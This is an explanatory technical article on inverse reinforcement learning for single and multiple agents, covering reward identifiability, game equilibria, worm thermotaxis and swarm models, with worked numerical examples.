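# Inverse reinforcement learning as an explanation of emergent behaviour in multi-agent systems

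## Rewards, policies and the inverse problem

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a family of methods for inferring an agent's preferences from its observed behaviour (Arora and Doshi, 2018). An agent here is anything that observes its surroundings and chooses actions, such as an animal, a robot, a simulated particle or a computer program. A reward function assigns a number to each situation or action, and IRL methods search for one that would make the observed behaviour a good choice.

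Most of this work concerns one agent at a time, but a smaller body of it tries to explain the patterns that groups form. Tracking software can measure from film how closely the headings of pigeons in a flock agree, but the film does not show why a particular bird turned when it did. Flocking is a standard example of emergent behaviour, which is a group pattern that arises from the members' interaction and is not stated in any single member's rule. Very simple rules can produce it. In the Vicsek model, each simulated particle turns towards the average heading of its neighbours, and when the noise is low the particles end up moving in roughly the same direction.

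Such a rule describes what each member does. A reward function is supposed to explain why. If a bird gains something by staying near others and loses something by colliding with them, turning with its neighbours may be the sensible thing to do. Whether such a function explains the flock's behaviour or only redescribes it depends a good deal on how researchers obtained the function and how many others would fit the behaviour equally well. Both issues are easier to see with a single agent.

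### One agent and its surroundings

The state is everything about the present situation that affects what happens next. For a pigeon, it might include the position and velocity of every bird in the air. The observation is the part of the state that the agent perceives, perhaps only the few nearest birds. At each time step the agent picks an action, such as turning left, and the world moves to a new state. The policy is the rule, possibly random, that the agent uses to pick an action from what it observes. A trajectory is the recorded sequence of states and, where known, actions.

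Rewards arrive at each step, and the agent cares about their long-run sum. Researchers usually discount that sum: a reward t steps ahead counts for γ^t of its face value, where γ is a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 ten steps away is worth about 0.35 now; with γ = 0.5 it is worth about a thousandth. The value of a state is the expected discounted sum of rewards from there on:

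V(s) = E[ r(s₀, a₀) + γ r(s₁, a₁) + γ² r(s₂, a₂) + … ], starting from s₀ = s.

Put together, the states, the actions, the reward function, the discount factor and the probabilities of moving from one state to another make up a Markov decision process. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, with no further memory of the past. The value of taking action a in state s, written Q(s, a), is then the immediate reward plus the discounted value of wherever the action leads:

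Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ E[V(s′)].

An agent that always picks the action with the highest Q follows an optimal policy. Q combines an action's immediate reward with the value of the state it leads to, and this division causes most of the difficulties discussed later.

Forward reinforcement learning starts from a given reward function and learns a policy by trial and error. Rawat and Rust (2026) point out in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that chess suits this method well because everyone agrees on the reward: 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. There is no agreed reward function for a pigeon's behaviour.

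### Turning the problem round

Russell (1998), in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)*, posed the inverse problem of finding the reward function an agent is optimising, given measurements of its behaviour over time in a variety of circumstances, measurements of its sensory inputs, and a model of the physical environment, including the agent's own body. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, gave the first algorithms for this problem. They had both engineering and scientific uses in mind. Engineers could recover the reward of a skilled demonstrator (the agent whose trajectories are the data) and train a machine on it, and scientists could find out what reward a natural system is optimising. A lecture from McGill University (2024) gives bee foraging and songbird vocalisation as examples of the scientific use. The study of flocks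 and schools is another.

A simpler way to use recordings of behaviour is to copy the behaviour. Behavioural cloning treats each recorded state-action pair as a labelled example and fits a policy to the pairs by supervised learning. It does not assume that the agent is good at anything or wants anything. If the aim is only to predict what the agent will do in situations much like the recorded ones, cloning may well be enough.

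The reason to look for a reward is that it should be shorter than the policy and should generalise better. A policy has to list a response to every situation, while "stay close, don't collide" fits on one line and still has implications for behaviour when the surroundings change. Economists have relied on the same argument for decades in what they call structural estimation. Denmark has long taxed new cars at one of the highest rates in the world, so Danish records vary too little to show the effect of a lower tax directly. Rawat and Rust describe how a team of economists instead estimated Danish car owners' preferences, then computed how people with those preferences would behave under tax rates that nobody had tried. The mathematics used in the two fields is close to identical. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II*, proves that the economists' standard model and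 the entropy-based version of IRL described below assign the same probabilities to the same behaviour.

### Rewards built from features

A reward function over thousands of states has thousands of unknowns, so early methods restricted it to a weighted sum of features. A feature is a measured quantity, such as a bird's distance to its nearest neighbour or the angle between its heading and the flock's. Writing φ(s) for the list of features in state s and w for the list of weights, the reward is

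R(s) = w·φ(s) = w₁φ₁(s) + w₂φ₂(s) + …

A large negative weight on distance means that separation is costly to the bird. The search for a reward function becomes a search for a handful of numbers, and researchers can read those numbers off and argue about them. (The catch is that a motive for which nobody wrote a feature cannot turn up in the answer.)

The feature expectations of a policy π, written μ(π), are the discounted sum of features that an agent collects on average when it follows π. Because the reward is linear in the features, the policy's expected total reward is w·μ(π). Two policies with the same feature expectations therefore have the same expected total reward, whatever the weights w.

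Maximum-margin methods look for weights under which the demonstrator beats every alternative policy by as much as possible. Some limit on the size of w is necessary, since otherwise doubling the weights would double the margin. In the version that Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng introduced in 2004, the search runs as a loop:

1. Take any policy to begin with, for instance a random one, and compute its feature expectations.
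2. Find the weights under which the demonstrator's feature expectations outscore those of every policy tried so far by the widest margin.
3. Solve the forward problem for those weights, and add the resulting policy to the list.
4. Go back to step 2, and stop once the best available margin is close to zero.

At that point no reward of the chosen form separates the demonstrator from what the loop has learned (strictly, from some mixture of the learned policies). If the learner's and the demonstrator's feature expectations differ by a vector of length at most ε, their scores differ by at most ε for any weights of length 1 or less, including the demonstrator's true weights. So the learner can perform about as well as the demonstrator without having found out what the demonstrator values. That is enough for an engineer but awkward for a biologist, who wants to know the weights.

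Margin methods also assume that the demonstrator's behaviour is clearly better than other behaviour. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) recommends them where one reward function is clearly better than the alternatives. Recorded animals rarely fit this assumption, because they hesitate, make mistakes and respond to things that nobody measured. There may then be no weights, apart from trivial ones, that make the recorded behaviour optimal.

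### The maximum-entropy model

Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the demand for optimality with a probability. Among all the distributions over paths that match the observed feature counts, they chose the one with the greatest entropy, which is to say the one that adds no preference beyond what the match requires. Where actions have certain outcomes, this leads to a simple formula:

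P(path) = exp(w·f(path)) / Z,

where f(path) is the sum of the features along the path and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. A path's probability grows exponentially with its total reward. Two paths with equal reward are equally likely, and a path with one unit more is about 2.7 times as likely. Bad choices become rare without becoming impossible, so a single blunder in the data no longer rules out a reward function.

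Fitting the weights means maximising the likelihood of the recorded paths. The slope of the log-likelihood is the observed feature counts minus the counts predicted by the current weights. As before, the procedure starts from a guessed reward, solves for the policy, compares it with the data, corrects the reward and repeats. If the recorded birds fly closer together than the model's birds, the weight on distance becomes more negative. The procedure stops when all the counts agree. In this setting the likelihood has no local peaks where the search could get stuck. However, each correction requires solving the forward problem again, and the classic version needs a list of all states and known probabilities of moving between them. That is manageable for a road map but much less so for a flock, because the number of joint arrangements grows exponentially with the number of birds.

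Ziebart and colleagues ran the first test on a road network of over 300,000 segments, using GPS records of more than 100,000 miles driven by 25 Pittsburgh taxi drivers over 12 weeks. Features described road type, speed, number of lanes and kinds of turn. After fitting the weights on a fifth of the usable trips, they predicted the routes of the other 7,403 from start and destination alone. On average, the predicted routes shared 78.8% of their distance with the real ones, compared with 75.3% for a maximum-margin method and 72.4% for a model in which drivers take the fastest route. The gain over the fastest-route model is real but modest, so a good fit is hard to judge without a simple model for comparison.

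The 2008 formula biases the model towards risk-taking when actions have uncertain outcomes, because it weights a path by its reward even when the reward came from luck, as though the agent could choose its luck. A later version, maximum causal entropy, corrects this by counting only the randomness in the agent's own choices. The agent picks each action by a softmax rule, with probability proportional to exp(Q(s, a)). Gleave and Toyer (2022) called this version the most popular formulation of IRL at the time in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*.

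### A single choice, worked through

Take the smallest possible case. An agent stands at a fork, goes left or right, collects a reward, and the episode ends. Nothing follows, so Q is just the reward. Under the softmax rule

P(left) = exp(r_left) / (exp(r_left) + exp(r_right)).

If the agent goes left 73% of the time, the odds of it going left are 73 to 27, or about 2.7 to 1. The natural logarithm of 2.7 is about 1, so left is worth about 1 more than right. If the 73% came from only 100 trials, sampling error alone would leave a 95% range of roughly 0.55 to 1.44 for the difference.

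Adding 10 to both rewards multiplies every term of the fraction by exp(10), which cancels, so the agent still goes left 73% of the time. Rewards of 1 and 0 therefore fit the data exactly as well as 11 and 10, or −4 and −5. The agent's choices show how much better one option is than the other, but not how high either reward is.

The unit of reward also depends on the assumed noise. If a noisier agent chooses with probability proportional to exp(r/2), the same 73% implies a reward difference of 2 instead of 1. Fixing the noise at 1 is a convention. Comparing the weights of two animals assumes that both are equally noisy, or that noise and strength of preference are the same thing.

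With longer episodes, the log-odds give the difference in Q, which combines immediate reward with discounted future value. If an agent goes left 73% of the time, the immediate reward for going left might be 1 higher. Equally, the immediate reward might be the same, but going left might lead to a state whose value is 1.1 higher, which at γ = 0.9 makes about the same difference to Q.

### What behaviour leaves open

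A reward function is identifiable if it is the only one consistent with the data under the stated assumptions. In IRL, many reward functions are consistent with the data, and Ng and Russell called this "degeneracy" a key issue in 2000.

The simplest example is a reward of zero everywhere. Every policy is optimal under it, so a method that requires only optimality cannot rule it out, whatever the observed behaviour. Multiplying all rewards by a positive number also leaves the optimal policy unchanged. The maximum-entropy model avoids both problems through its assumptions. Under the model, zero rewards would make the agent at the fork go left half the time, which the data contradict, and the fixed noise level sets the scale of the rewards.

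A subtler ambiguity remains, because some changes to the reward never change the optimal policy. In *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) studied reward shaping, which means adding rewards to help an agent learn. They showed that the optimal policy stays the same if the reward added for every move from state s to state s′ is γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), where Φ, called a potential, assigns any number to each state. Along a trajectory the additions cancel in pairs, leaving only −Φ at the starting state, which no action can affect. They also showed that, apart from rescaling, no other addition preserves the optimal policy in every environment.

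Suppose a bird can fly from its nest to a feeder via a hedge or a pond, and only the feeder carries a reward. Let the discount factor γ be 0.9, and give the hedge a potential of 5 and everything else 0. Flying from nest to hedge now earns an extra 0.9 × 5 = 4.5. Flying from hedge to feeder loses 5, which is discounted to −4.5 because it comes one step later. The two changes cancel, so the bird behaves exactly as before, but anyone who saw the new rewards would conclude that it likes flying to the hedge and dislikes leaving it.

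In a flock, the same construction connects a reward for being near other birds with a reward for getting nearer to them. These sound like different motives, but with a suitable potential they can produce identical flight.

Kang states that in the softmax model, with known transition probabilities and a known discount factor, two reward functions produce the same policy if and only if they differ by a shaping term. Counting makes this plausible. With 100 states and 4 actions there are 400 rewards to find, but a policy has only 300 free numbers, because the four probabilities in each state must add up to 1. The missing 100 numbers, one per state, match the potential that defines a shaping term. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) shows that for any value function, some reward function yields both that value function and the observed policy. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement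 Learning* (2026) shows that rewards in states the agent never visits can also change freely without affecting the recorded behaviour.

Equivalent rewards can stop being equivalent when the environment changes. Suppose a wind now blows the bird off course half the time it heads for the hedge, so that it lands at the pond. Under the shaped table it still receives 4.5 for setting out but loses the 5 only half the time, an average gain of 2.25 that is absent from the original reward. Rawat and Rust stress that rewards can fit the old behaviour equally well yet predict different behaviour in a new environment. IRL's supposed advantage over cloning, that what it learns transfers, therefore depends on having picked the right one among the equivalent rewards.

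Extra data or assumptions can narrow the set of rewards that explain the same behaviour. Economists often fix the reward of one "anchor" action in every state. For a bird, the reward for gliding straight on might be set to zero. A wrong anchor gives wrong rewards even when they fit the behaviour perfectly. Observing the same agent in two sufficiently different environments can determine the reward up to an added constant. Assuming that the reward depends only on the state, or on a few features, also helps if the way actions move the agent between states meets certain conditions. Most studies of groups assume that the reward depends on a few features, so their findings depend partly on which features the researchers chose.

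All of these remedies assume the softmax rule. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, treat this as a separate difficulty, because any method that infers reward from behaviour needs a model of how reward produces behaviour, and that model may be wrong. More data reduces the sampling error at the fork, but it does not correct the error that comes from assuming softmax when the animal chooses in some other way.

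### A worm on a temperature gradient

The roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans* remembers the temperature at which it grew up, and later seeks it out if it was fed there or moves away from it if it starved. In *Identification of animal behavioral strategies by inverse reinforcement learning*, Yamaguchi, Naoki and colleagues (2018) used IRL to study how the worm does this. They believed theirs was the first IRL analysis of a freely behaving animal.

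They raised worms at 20 °C. In each run, they placed 80 to 150 of them on an agar plate with a temperature gradient spanning 14–20, 17–23 or 20–26 °C, and software tracked each worm for an hour. They defined the state as temperature and its current rate of change, and left out position on the plate, which a worm has no means of knowing.

Their model has no explicit actions. A worm left to itself drifts on in roughly its present direction, with some noise, and the researchers wrote this "passive" motion down as a probability p(s′|s) of the next state. The worm can bend the odds towards states it values, at a cost that grows with the departure from passive motion. The best policy then has a simple form, in which the probability of moving to s′ is proportional to

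p(s′|s) × exp(v(s′)),

where v is the value function. Yamaguchi and colleagues chose the v that made the recorded tracks most likely, with a penalty on abrupt jumps between neighbouring states, and computed the reward from it:

r(s) = v(s) − log Σ p(s′|s) exp(v(s′)), summing over the next states s′.

A constant added to v cancels in this formula, and no shaping term can be added because the reward depends only on the state and p is fixed in advance. This removes the ambiguity, but a different assumption about how an idle worm drifts would have given a different reward.

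For fed worms, the fitted value was highest at 20 °C with no change in temperature, as expected. The worms favoured warming below 20 °C and cooling above it, so they were using the rate of change as well as the temperature itself. They also tended to move along lines of constant temperature, whatever that temperature was. Starved worms also tended to follow these lines, but their fitted value was low at 20 °C, and they did not use the rate of change to move away from it.

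A worm could also reach 20 °C by, for instance, responding to temperature alone or switching abruptly between liking warmth and liking cold. All of these strategies end with worms gathered at 20 °C, so their final positions don't show which one they used, but the fitted value function does. It therefore seems fair to say that inverse reinforcement learning explains the behaviour, although most of the explanation comes from the value function, which describes the worm's strategy, and little comes from the underlying reward.

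Several checks support the result. In cross-validation, a model with both temperature and its rate of change predicted the next state significantly better than one with temperature alone. When applied to 1,000 sets of shuffled temperature records, the method almost never produced patterns as strong as the real ones (p < 0.001). Worms simulated from the fitted values converged on 20 °C, but this is weaker evidence because the model had been fitted to worms that did the same. The most convincing evidence comes from worms that Yamaguchi and colleagues bred without the AFD neurons, which sense the rate of change of temperature. In these worms, the fitted values no longer depended on the rate, and the animals headed for the cold. Removing AWC, a different type of temperature-sensing neuron, left the pattern intact. The method captured gradual turns but not the occasional sharp ones, which contribute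 few data points.

Researchers have continued to apply inverse reinforcement learning to single animals. Ashwood, Jha and Pillow (2022), for example, applied it to animals navigating a maze. The worm study counts as a single-agent study, even though each plate held about a hundred worms, because the worms rarely touched at that density and Yamaguchi and colleagues treated their influence on one another as negligible. They could therefore model each worm's environment as the plate alone. A pigeon's environment, however, consists largely of other pigeons that are also making choices, so the Markov decision process must be replaced by a Markov game, in which several agents act at once and each has its own reward.

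## A two-player game: what changes when a second agent acts

In a Markov game, the next state depends on the joint action, which is the list of every agent's actions. Each agent's reward can also depend on the joint action, and is written Rⁱ(s, a) for agent i, where s is the state and a is the joint action. For example, a pigeon's reward for turning left may depend on whether its neighbour also turned left. Each agent follows its own policy and, given the state, chooses independently of the others, so the probability of a joint action is the product of the individual probabilities.

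If every pigeon but one follows a fixed policy, the remaining pigeon faces an ordinary Markov decision process in which the others are part of the environment. But each pigeon's best action depends on the policies the others follow, so a policy can be optimal only as a response to those policies. To infer a reward from a group's behaviour, researchers must therefore replace the assumption of optimality with an assumption about what each agent expects of the others.

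### Nash and quantal response equilibrium

The usual choice is an equilibrium. A set of policies is a Nash equilibrium if no agent can raise its own value by changing its policy while the others keep theirs:

Vⁱ(πⁱ, π⁻ⁱ) ≥ Vⁱ(π′, π⁻ⁱ) for every agent i, every state and every alternative policy π′,

where π⁻ⁱ stands for the policies of everyone except i. A game can have several such equilibria. If all cars drive on the left, no driver gains by switching, and the same is true if they all drive on the right.

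A quantal response equilibrium is the noisy version, and it extends the softmax rule to several agents. With two agents, A and B, whose policies are μ and ν, A's policy satisfies

μ(a|s) ∝ exp( Σ_b ν(b|s) Q(s, a, b) / λ ),

and B's policy satisfies the same formula with the roles swapped. The sum averages the value of A's action over what B might do, and λ is the noise level. When λ is very large, both agents choose at random. As λ shrinks towards zero, they approach a Nash equilibrium. Virk, Amaglobeli and Syed (2025), in *Blind Inverse Game Theory*, note that the noisy version often fits human behaviour better.

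Under both concepts, each agent's expectations about the others are correct. That is a strong assumption to make about a pigeon.

### Two agents at a fork

Put a second agent at the fork from the previous section. A earns x for going left if B also goes left, y for going left if B goes right, and 0 for going right. B goes left 80% of the time and A goes left 73% of the time. With the noise level at 1, the log-odds of A's choice, which are about 1, equal the average advantage of going left:

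0.8x + 0.2y = 1.

This is one equation with two unknowns, and very different agents satisfy it.

| x | y | What A is like | A goes left if B does so 80% of the time | A goes left if B does so 50% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Ignores B | 73% | 73% |
| 1.25 | 0 | Likes going left only in company | 73% | 65% |
| 2 | −3 | Strongly wants to match B | 73% | 38% |

A million more trials with B at 80% would not rule out any of the three rows in the table. A researcher who treated B as a fixed part of the environment would conclude that left is worth 1 to A and predict 73% whatever B did. This is the first row, and the data give no reason to prefer it to the other two.

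Once B's behaviour changes, the three explanations come apart. Suppose B starts going left half the time and A's share falls to 65%. The second equation is 0.5x + 0.5y ≈ 0.62, and the only solution of the pair is close to x = 1.25, y = 0. The effect of B on A's reward is

x − y = (change in A's log-odds) / (change in B's frequency) ≈ 0.375 / 0.3 = 1.25.

Dividing by 0.3 also magnifies the sampling error. With 100 trials in each condition, and B's frequencies known exactly, the standard error of x − y is about 1.0, which is too large to rule out that A ignores B. Reducing the standard error to 0.25 would take about 1,600 trials per condition.

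Whatever changes B's behaviour must not also change A's rewards. If B goes left less often because someone has removed the food there, A's reward for going left has probably changed too, and the two equations no longer have the same unknowns. Economists call this requirement an exclusion restriction. *An Empirical Framework for Discrete Games with Costly Information Acquisition* (2025), for example, relies on variables that affect one player's payoff but not the rival's. At the fork, an experimenter could meet the requirement by moving food that only B eats.

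The inferred rewards also depend on the assumed equilibrium. Suppose A wrongly believes that B goes left half the time. Then the 73% implies 0.5x + 0.5y = 1, so (2, 0) fits and (1.25, 0) no longer does. Or suppose that A and B play an exact Nash equilibrium. An agent without noise randomises only between options it values equally, so 0.8x + 0.2y must be 0, and (1, −4) fits. A's inferred rewards would then be the same whether A went left 73% of the time or 20%. *Discerning Solution Concepts* (2019) gives conditions under which data can distinguish between such assumptions. These conditions again require variables that are specific to each agent and vary over a wide range.

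### One equilibrium, many games

Freihaut and Ramponi (2025), in *On Feasible Rewards in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study what a single observed equilibrium reveals about the agents' rewards in general-sum games, where the agents' interests may coincide, conflict or partly conflict. They call a reward function feasible if the observed policies are a Nash equilibrium under it, and they examine the full set of feasible rewards.

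The paper's running example is a game in which two hunters each choose between stag and hare. Both always hunting stag is an equilibrium if and only if neither hunter would gain by switching to hare while the other keeps hunting stag. The table shows the first hunter's rewards in one version of the game and in two alternatives from the paper that also fit this behaviour. The second hunter's rewards mirror the first's.

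| First hunter, second hunter | Original game | Alternative 1 | Alternative 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stag, stag | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Hare, stag | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Stag, hare | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Hare, hare | 1 | −1 | −10 |

In the original game, hunting hare together is a second equilibrium. In alternative 1, stag is the better choice whatever the other hunter does, so that equilibrium disappears. In alternative 2, hunting hare together is very bad for both hunters, and there are new equilibria in which one hunts stag and the other hare. A researcher who only saw the two hunt stag together could not tell the three games apart.

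The general condition for games with states is similar. Assume that the observed policies involve no randomness. As long as the others keep to their observed actions, a feasible reward for agent i has the form

Rⁱ(s, a) = Vⁱ(s) − γ E[Vⁱ(s′)] − Aⁱ(s, a),

where Aⁱ is zero if agent i also takes its observed action and any non-negative number if it does not. The first two terms are the shaping ambiguity familiar from the single-agent case, and the third is a penalty of unknown size for deviating. When any other agent departs from its observed action, agent i's reward is completely free. In a flock of ten birds with three actions each, every state has 3¹⁰ = 59,049 joint actions, and the condition restricts a given bird's reward in only three of them.

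This matters more than the single-agent ambiguity. With one agent, all optimal policies for a given reward have the same value, so a learner that picks a different one loses nothing under that reward. But equilibria can differ in value. In the original game, the hunters earn 3 each if both hunt stag and 1 each if both hunt hare. Freihaut and Ramponi therefore judge a recovered reward by what they call the Nash imitation gap. They compute an equilibrium from the recovered reward, apply its policies in the true game, and measure the most any agent could gain by deviating alone.

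They also bound the number of samples needed to keep this gap small. The bound grows with the product of the agents' numbers of actions, and so exponentially with the number of agents. It assumes a "generative model", which lets the researcher sample what happens after any joint action in any state. A simulator makes this easy, but it is impossible with wild pigeons. Freihaut and Ramponi also consider a stricter definition, under which a feasible reward must preserve every equilibrium of the original game. This would exclude the two alternatives in the table, but an observer has usually seen only one equilibrium, and computing even one is intractable in general-sum Markov games.

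Agents that randomise reveal more about their payoffs, but this information can be hard to learn from samples. In *Optimal Rates for Feasible Payoff Set Estimation in Games*, Barbara, Poiani and colleagues (2026) studied two agents who repeatedly play the same one-shot game with fixed strategies. If an agent never uses its first action, the second must have at least as high a payoff. If it uses the first action once in a million rounds, the two payoffs must be exactly equal. These cases can't be distinguished with a sample of reasonable size, yet their sets of feasible payoffs differ greatly. Barbara and colleagues prove that the set can be impossible to learn from samples unless every action in use has some minimum probability. If the agents are allowed to fall short of a perfect response by a small amount α, the set can be learned, but the number of samples needed grows in proportion to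 1/α.

### What noise and separable rewards add

In a quantal response equilibrium every action has some probability, and its logarithm measures how attractive the action is. Freihaut and Ramponi show that A's reward must then satisfy

Σ_b ν(b|s) R(s, a, b) = λ log μ(a|s) + V(s) − γ Σ_b ν(b|s) Σ_s′ P(s′|s, a, b) V(s′).

The left side is A's reward for action a, averaged over B's actions. At the fork, it is 0.8x + 0.2y. The right side contains only observable quantities and the value function V, which can be chosen as freely as with one agent. The single-agent results therefore apply to the average, but they don't determine A's reward for each of B's possible actions.

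Rare actions also make A's reward harder to estimate. Solving the equation for A's reward when B goes right requires dividing by the probability that B goes right, so if that probability is 20%, any error is multiplied by five. In Freihaut and Ramponi's sample bound, halving the minimum probability of an action multiplies the number of samples by sixteen.

Noise helps recover the hunters' rewards. In Freihaut and Ramponi's example, the two hunters have the same reward table but different noise levels, which the researcher knows, and they hunt stag 78% and 89% of the time. Each therefore faces a partner who hunts stag at a different rate, which gives two equations for the same two unknowns. Solving them shows that stag beats hare by about 3 when the partner hunts stag, and hare beats stag by about 1 when the partner hunts hare. These differences match the original game and rule out the two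 alternatives, but the levels of the rewards remain unknown. The method is the same as watching A while B changes from 80% to 50%, except that the variation comes from comparing two agents who are assumed to share one reward table.

Freihaut and Ramponi also value noise because it leaves the game with a single equilibrium. This is true in zero-sum games, but in other games only when there is enough noise. If both hunters had a noise level of 0.25, hunting stag almost always and hunting stag about 3% of the time would both satisfy the equations. The inference still works because it uses the observed frequencies, but anyone predicting behaviour from the recovered reward would have to guess which equilibrium the hunters will reach.

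A stronger assumption is that the reward is additively separable, meaning that it is a sum of one term for A's action and one for B's:

R(s, a, b) = R₁(s, a) + R₂(s, b).

Freihaut and Ramponi show that the reward is unique up to an added constant in zero-sum games of this kind when the noise levels, policies and transition probabilities are known. At the fork, separability forces x to equal y, so of the three agents in the first table only the one that ignores B remains. Separability removes the ambiguity by ruling out any wish to match another agent's action, which seems a serious limitation in a study of flocking. The limitation is less serious if the reward depends on positions, because a bird can then value states in which it is near its neighbours, even if it does not care which way they turn at that moment.

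### Rank conditions in competitive games

In a zero-sum game, whatever one agent gains the other loses, so both agents' choices are evidence about the same rewards. Suppose the fork were such a game. B would lose an average of 0.73x by going left and 0.73y by going right. B goes left 80% of the time, which gives log-odds of about 1.39, so

0.73(y − x) = 1.39.

Together with 0.8x + 0.2y = 1, this gives x ≈ 0.62 and y ≈ 2.52. One observed equilibrium now determines both numbers, and none of the three earlier pairs still fits.

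Liao, Zhu and colleagues (2026) give the general version in *Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games*. They write the payoff of each pair of actions as a weighted sum of d features, with unknown weights and a known noise level. If the agents have m and n actions, comparing each agent's actions with a baseline action gives m + n − 2 linear equations for the weights. The weights are unique if and only if the coefficient matrix has rank d, meaning that d of the equations are independent. The condition holds at the fork, where there are two equations and two unknowns. In a game with five actions each and no features to reduce the number of unknowns, eight equations would be too few to determine the 25 payoffs.

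When the condition fails, Liao and colleagues keep the whole set of weights that satisfy the equations, limiting their overall size so that the set stays bounded. With a finite sample, they allow the equations to be slightly off and shrink the tolerance as data accumulate. The error in the estimated set then falls in proportion to one over the square root of the number of samples.

They tested both cases on simulated games, with 1,000 to 1,000,000 samples and 100 repetitions at each size. With two features, and four actions for one agent and six for the other, the estimated weights converged on the true ones. With six features and six actions each, the estimated weights did not reliably approach the true ones, because too few of the ten equations for the six weights were independent. The behaviour predicted from those estimates still converged on the true behaviour. So a recovered reward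 can reproduce the recorded behaviour almost perfectly and still be wrong, even with a million samples and agents that obey the model exactly. Likewise, if a flock simulated from a recovered reward looks right, the reward may still be wrong.

For Markov games, Liao and colleagues first recover Q from the agents' choices and then subtract the discounted value of the next state to get the reward. Because that value depends on everything that happens later, the reward at a given step is unique only if the rank condition holds at that step and every later one. They estimate the transition probabilities from the same data, but assume that both rewards and transitions are linear in the chosen features. Their basic method also requires the agents to visit every state often enough. In a simulation with four states, five actions per agent and six time steps, raising the sample from 10,000 to 100,000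 reduced the error in predicted behaviour by about two thirds, from 0.0071 to 0.0024, but reduced the error in the reward by only about 40%.

Another assumption is that the noise level is known. If it isn't, the scale of the rewards can't be determined, just as with one agent. Virk and colleagues make the solution unique again by fixing the overall size of the weights, while still requiring that the rank condition holds and that the agents do not choose entirely at random. If the assumed size is wrong, all the weights are wrong by the same factor, but their proportions are still correct. Those proportions may well be enough for a biologist who wants to know whether a fish cares more about company or shelter.

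### How much variation is enough

A flock is not a zero-sum game, so one bird's choices do not automatically reveal another's rewards. Researchers again need variation in the other birds' behaviour. In *What Variation Identifies Payoffs in a Dynamic Game?*, Liu and Lin (2026) work out how much variation is needed.

Two separate ambiguities affect the inferred rewards. The first comes from reward shaping. As with one agent, if the rewards are unrestricted, removing this ambiguity requires a second environment with different transition probabilities. The second comes from averaging over the other agents' actions, and removing it requires those agents to follow different policies. Neither kind of variation can replace the other, so studying more environments does not resolve the averages if the other agents follow too few policies.

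With M states and B possible combinations of the others' actions, the minimum number of different policies is

(MB − 1) / (M − 1), rounded up.

The smallest case has two states, one other agent, and two actions for each agent, so there are eight unknown rewards. Each policy of the other agent gives one equation per state. Three policies in one environment give six equations, which are too few to determine the rewards. Repeating the policies in a second environment brings the total to twelve equations. Seven of these are independent, which is enough to determine the rewards up to an added constant. The analysis assumes that the discount factor and the noise distribution are known and that the agent's rewards do not change.

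A flock requires far more policies. With 100 states and nine neighbours that each have three actions, B is 19,683 and the formula gives 19,882 different policies. Features reduce this number. If each neighbour's action adds a separate amount to the reward, 19 quantities replace the 19,683 combinations, and 20 policies are enough. Liu and Lin also show that one environment can then be enough.

Even then, the policies may be too similar to be useful. If the other agent chooses an action 50.0%, 50.1% and 50.2% of the time, the three policies differ enough to make the rewards unique in theory, but the rewards are almost impossible to measure. A tenfold drop in variation requires about a hundred times as much data when neighbours' effects simply add up, and about ten thousand times as much when the reward depends on what two neighbours do jointly.

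Liu and Lin illustrate the problem with American and Southwest, two US airlines. On the routes where both appear, Southwest was active in 95.4% of the 2,204 route-quarters in the data, which left few examples of how American behaves without it. Even the most precisely measured effect of Southwest on American's payoff had an uncertainty interval 52.7 units wide on the log-odds scale, while American's observed behaviour spanned only 8.9. Narrowing the interval to 8.9 units would take roughly 35 times as much information. Birds that nearly always fly in the same formation are likely to pose the same problem.

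One way round this problem is to assume that every member of the group has the same reward function. A bird at the edge of a flock and a bird in the middle then have the same preferences but different neighbours, like the two hunters with one reward table. A single recording therefore contains much of the variation that would otherwise require several experiments. *DIML* (2026) similarly looks for one shared mechanism that turns everyone's actions into payoffs, rather than a private reward for each agent. Assuming a shared reward is safest for simulated particles that all follow the same rule. In a group of animals, real differences between individuals would distort the shared reward or be mistaken for noise.

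## Simulated particles and spins: one reward for a whole swarm

In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Swarm Systems*, Šošić, KhudaBukhsh and colleagues (2017) tested a shared reward on two standard models from physics. Earlier multi-agent methods had assumed either a central controller or agents that know the state of the whole group, neither of which suits a flock. Šošić and colleagues instead looked for one reward function that each agent could compute from what it perceives nearby, and that would recreate the group pattern if every agent pursued it.

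### The swarm model

Their model, the swarMDP, consists of a prototype agent and N copies of it. The prototype has a set of local states, observations and actions, a policy, and a reward function. The model also specifies how the agents' joint actions change the swarm's state, and what each agent observes in each swarm state. In a school of fish, the observation might be the angle between a fish's heading and the average heading of its neighbours. The policy and the reward R(o) depend only on the current observation o.

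The agents must be interchangeable. If two agents swap local states, their observations must swap too, and the swarm must then evolve as it would have without the swap, except with those two agents exchanged. This rules out swarms with a leader, or with one bird that sees better than the rest.

If all agents follow the same policy, the value V⁽ⁿ⁾(s) of swarm state s to agent n is the usual expected discounted sum, with each reward depending on what agent n itself observes at that step. The agent can't use this value directly, because it doesn't see s. Šošić and colleagues therefore define a local value, V⁽ⁿ⁾(o), which averages V⁽ⁿ⁾(s) over all the swarm states that agent n might be in when it observes o. They prove that the local value is the same for every agent:

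1. Let σ(s) be the swarm state s with agents 1 and 2 swapped. Agent 2 now observes what agent 1 observed before and has the same prospects, so V⁽¹⁾(s) = V⁽²⁾(σ(s)).
2. Suppose s and σ(s) are equally likely at the start, as they are when positions and headings are random. Because the agents are interchangeable, s and σ(s) stay equally likely at every later time. The probability of s when agent 1 observes o therefore equals the probability of σ(s) when agent 2 observes o.
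3. The two local values are averages of the same numbers with the same weights, so they are equal.

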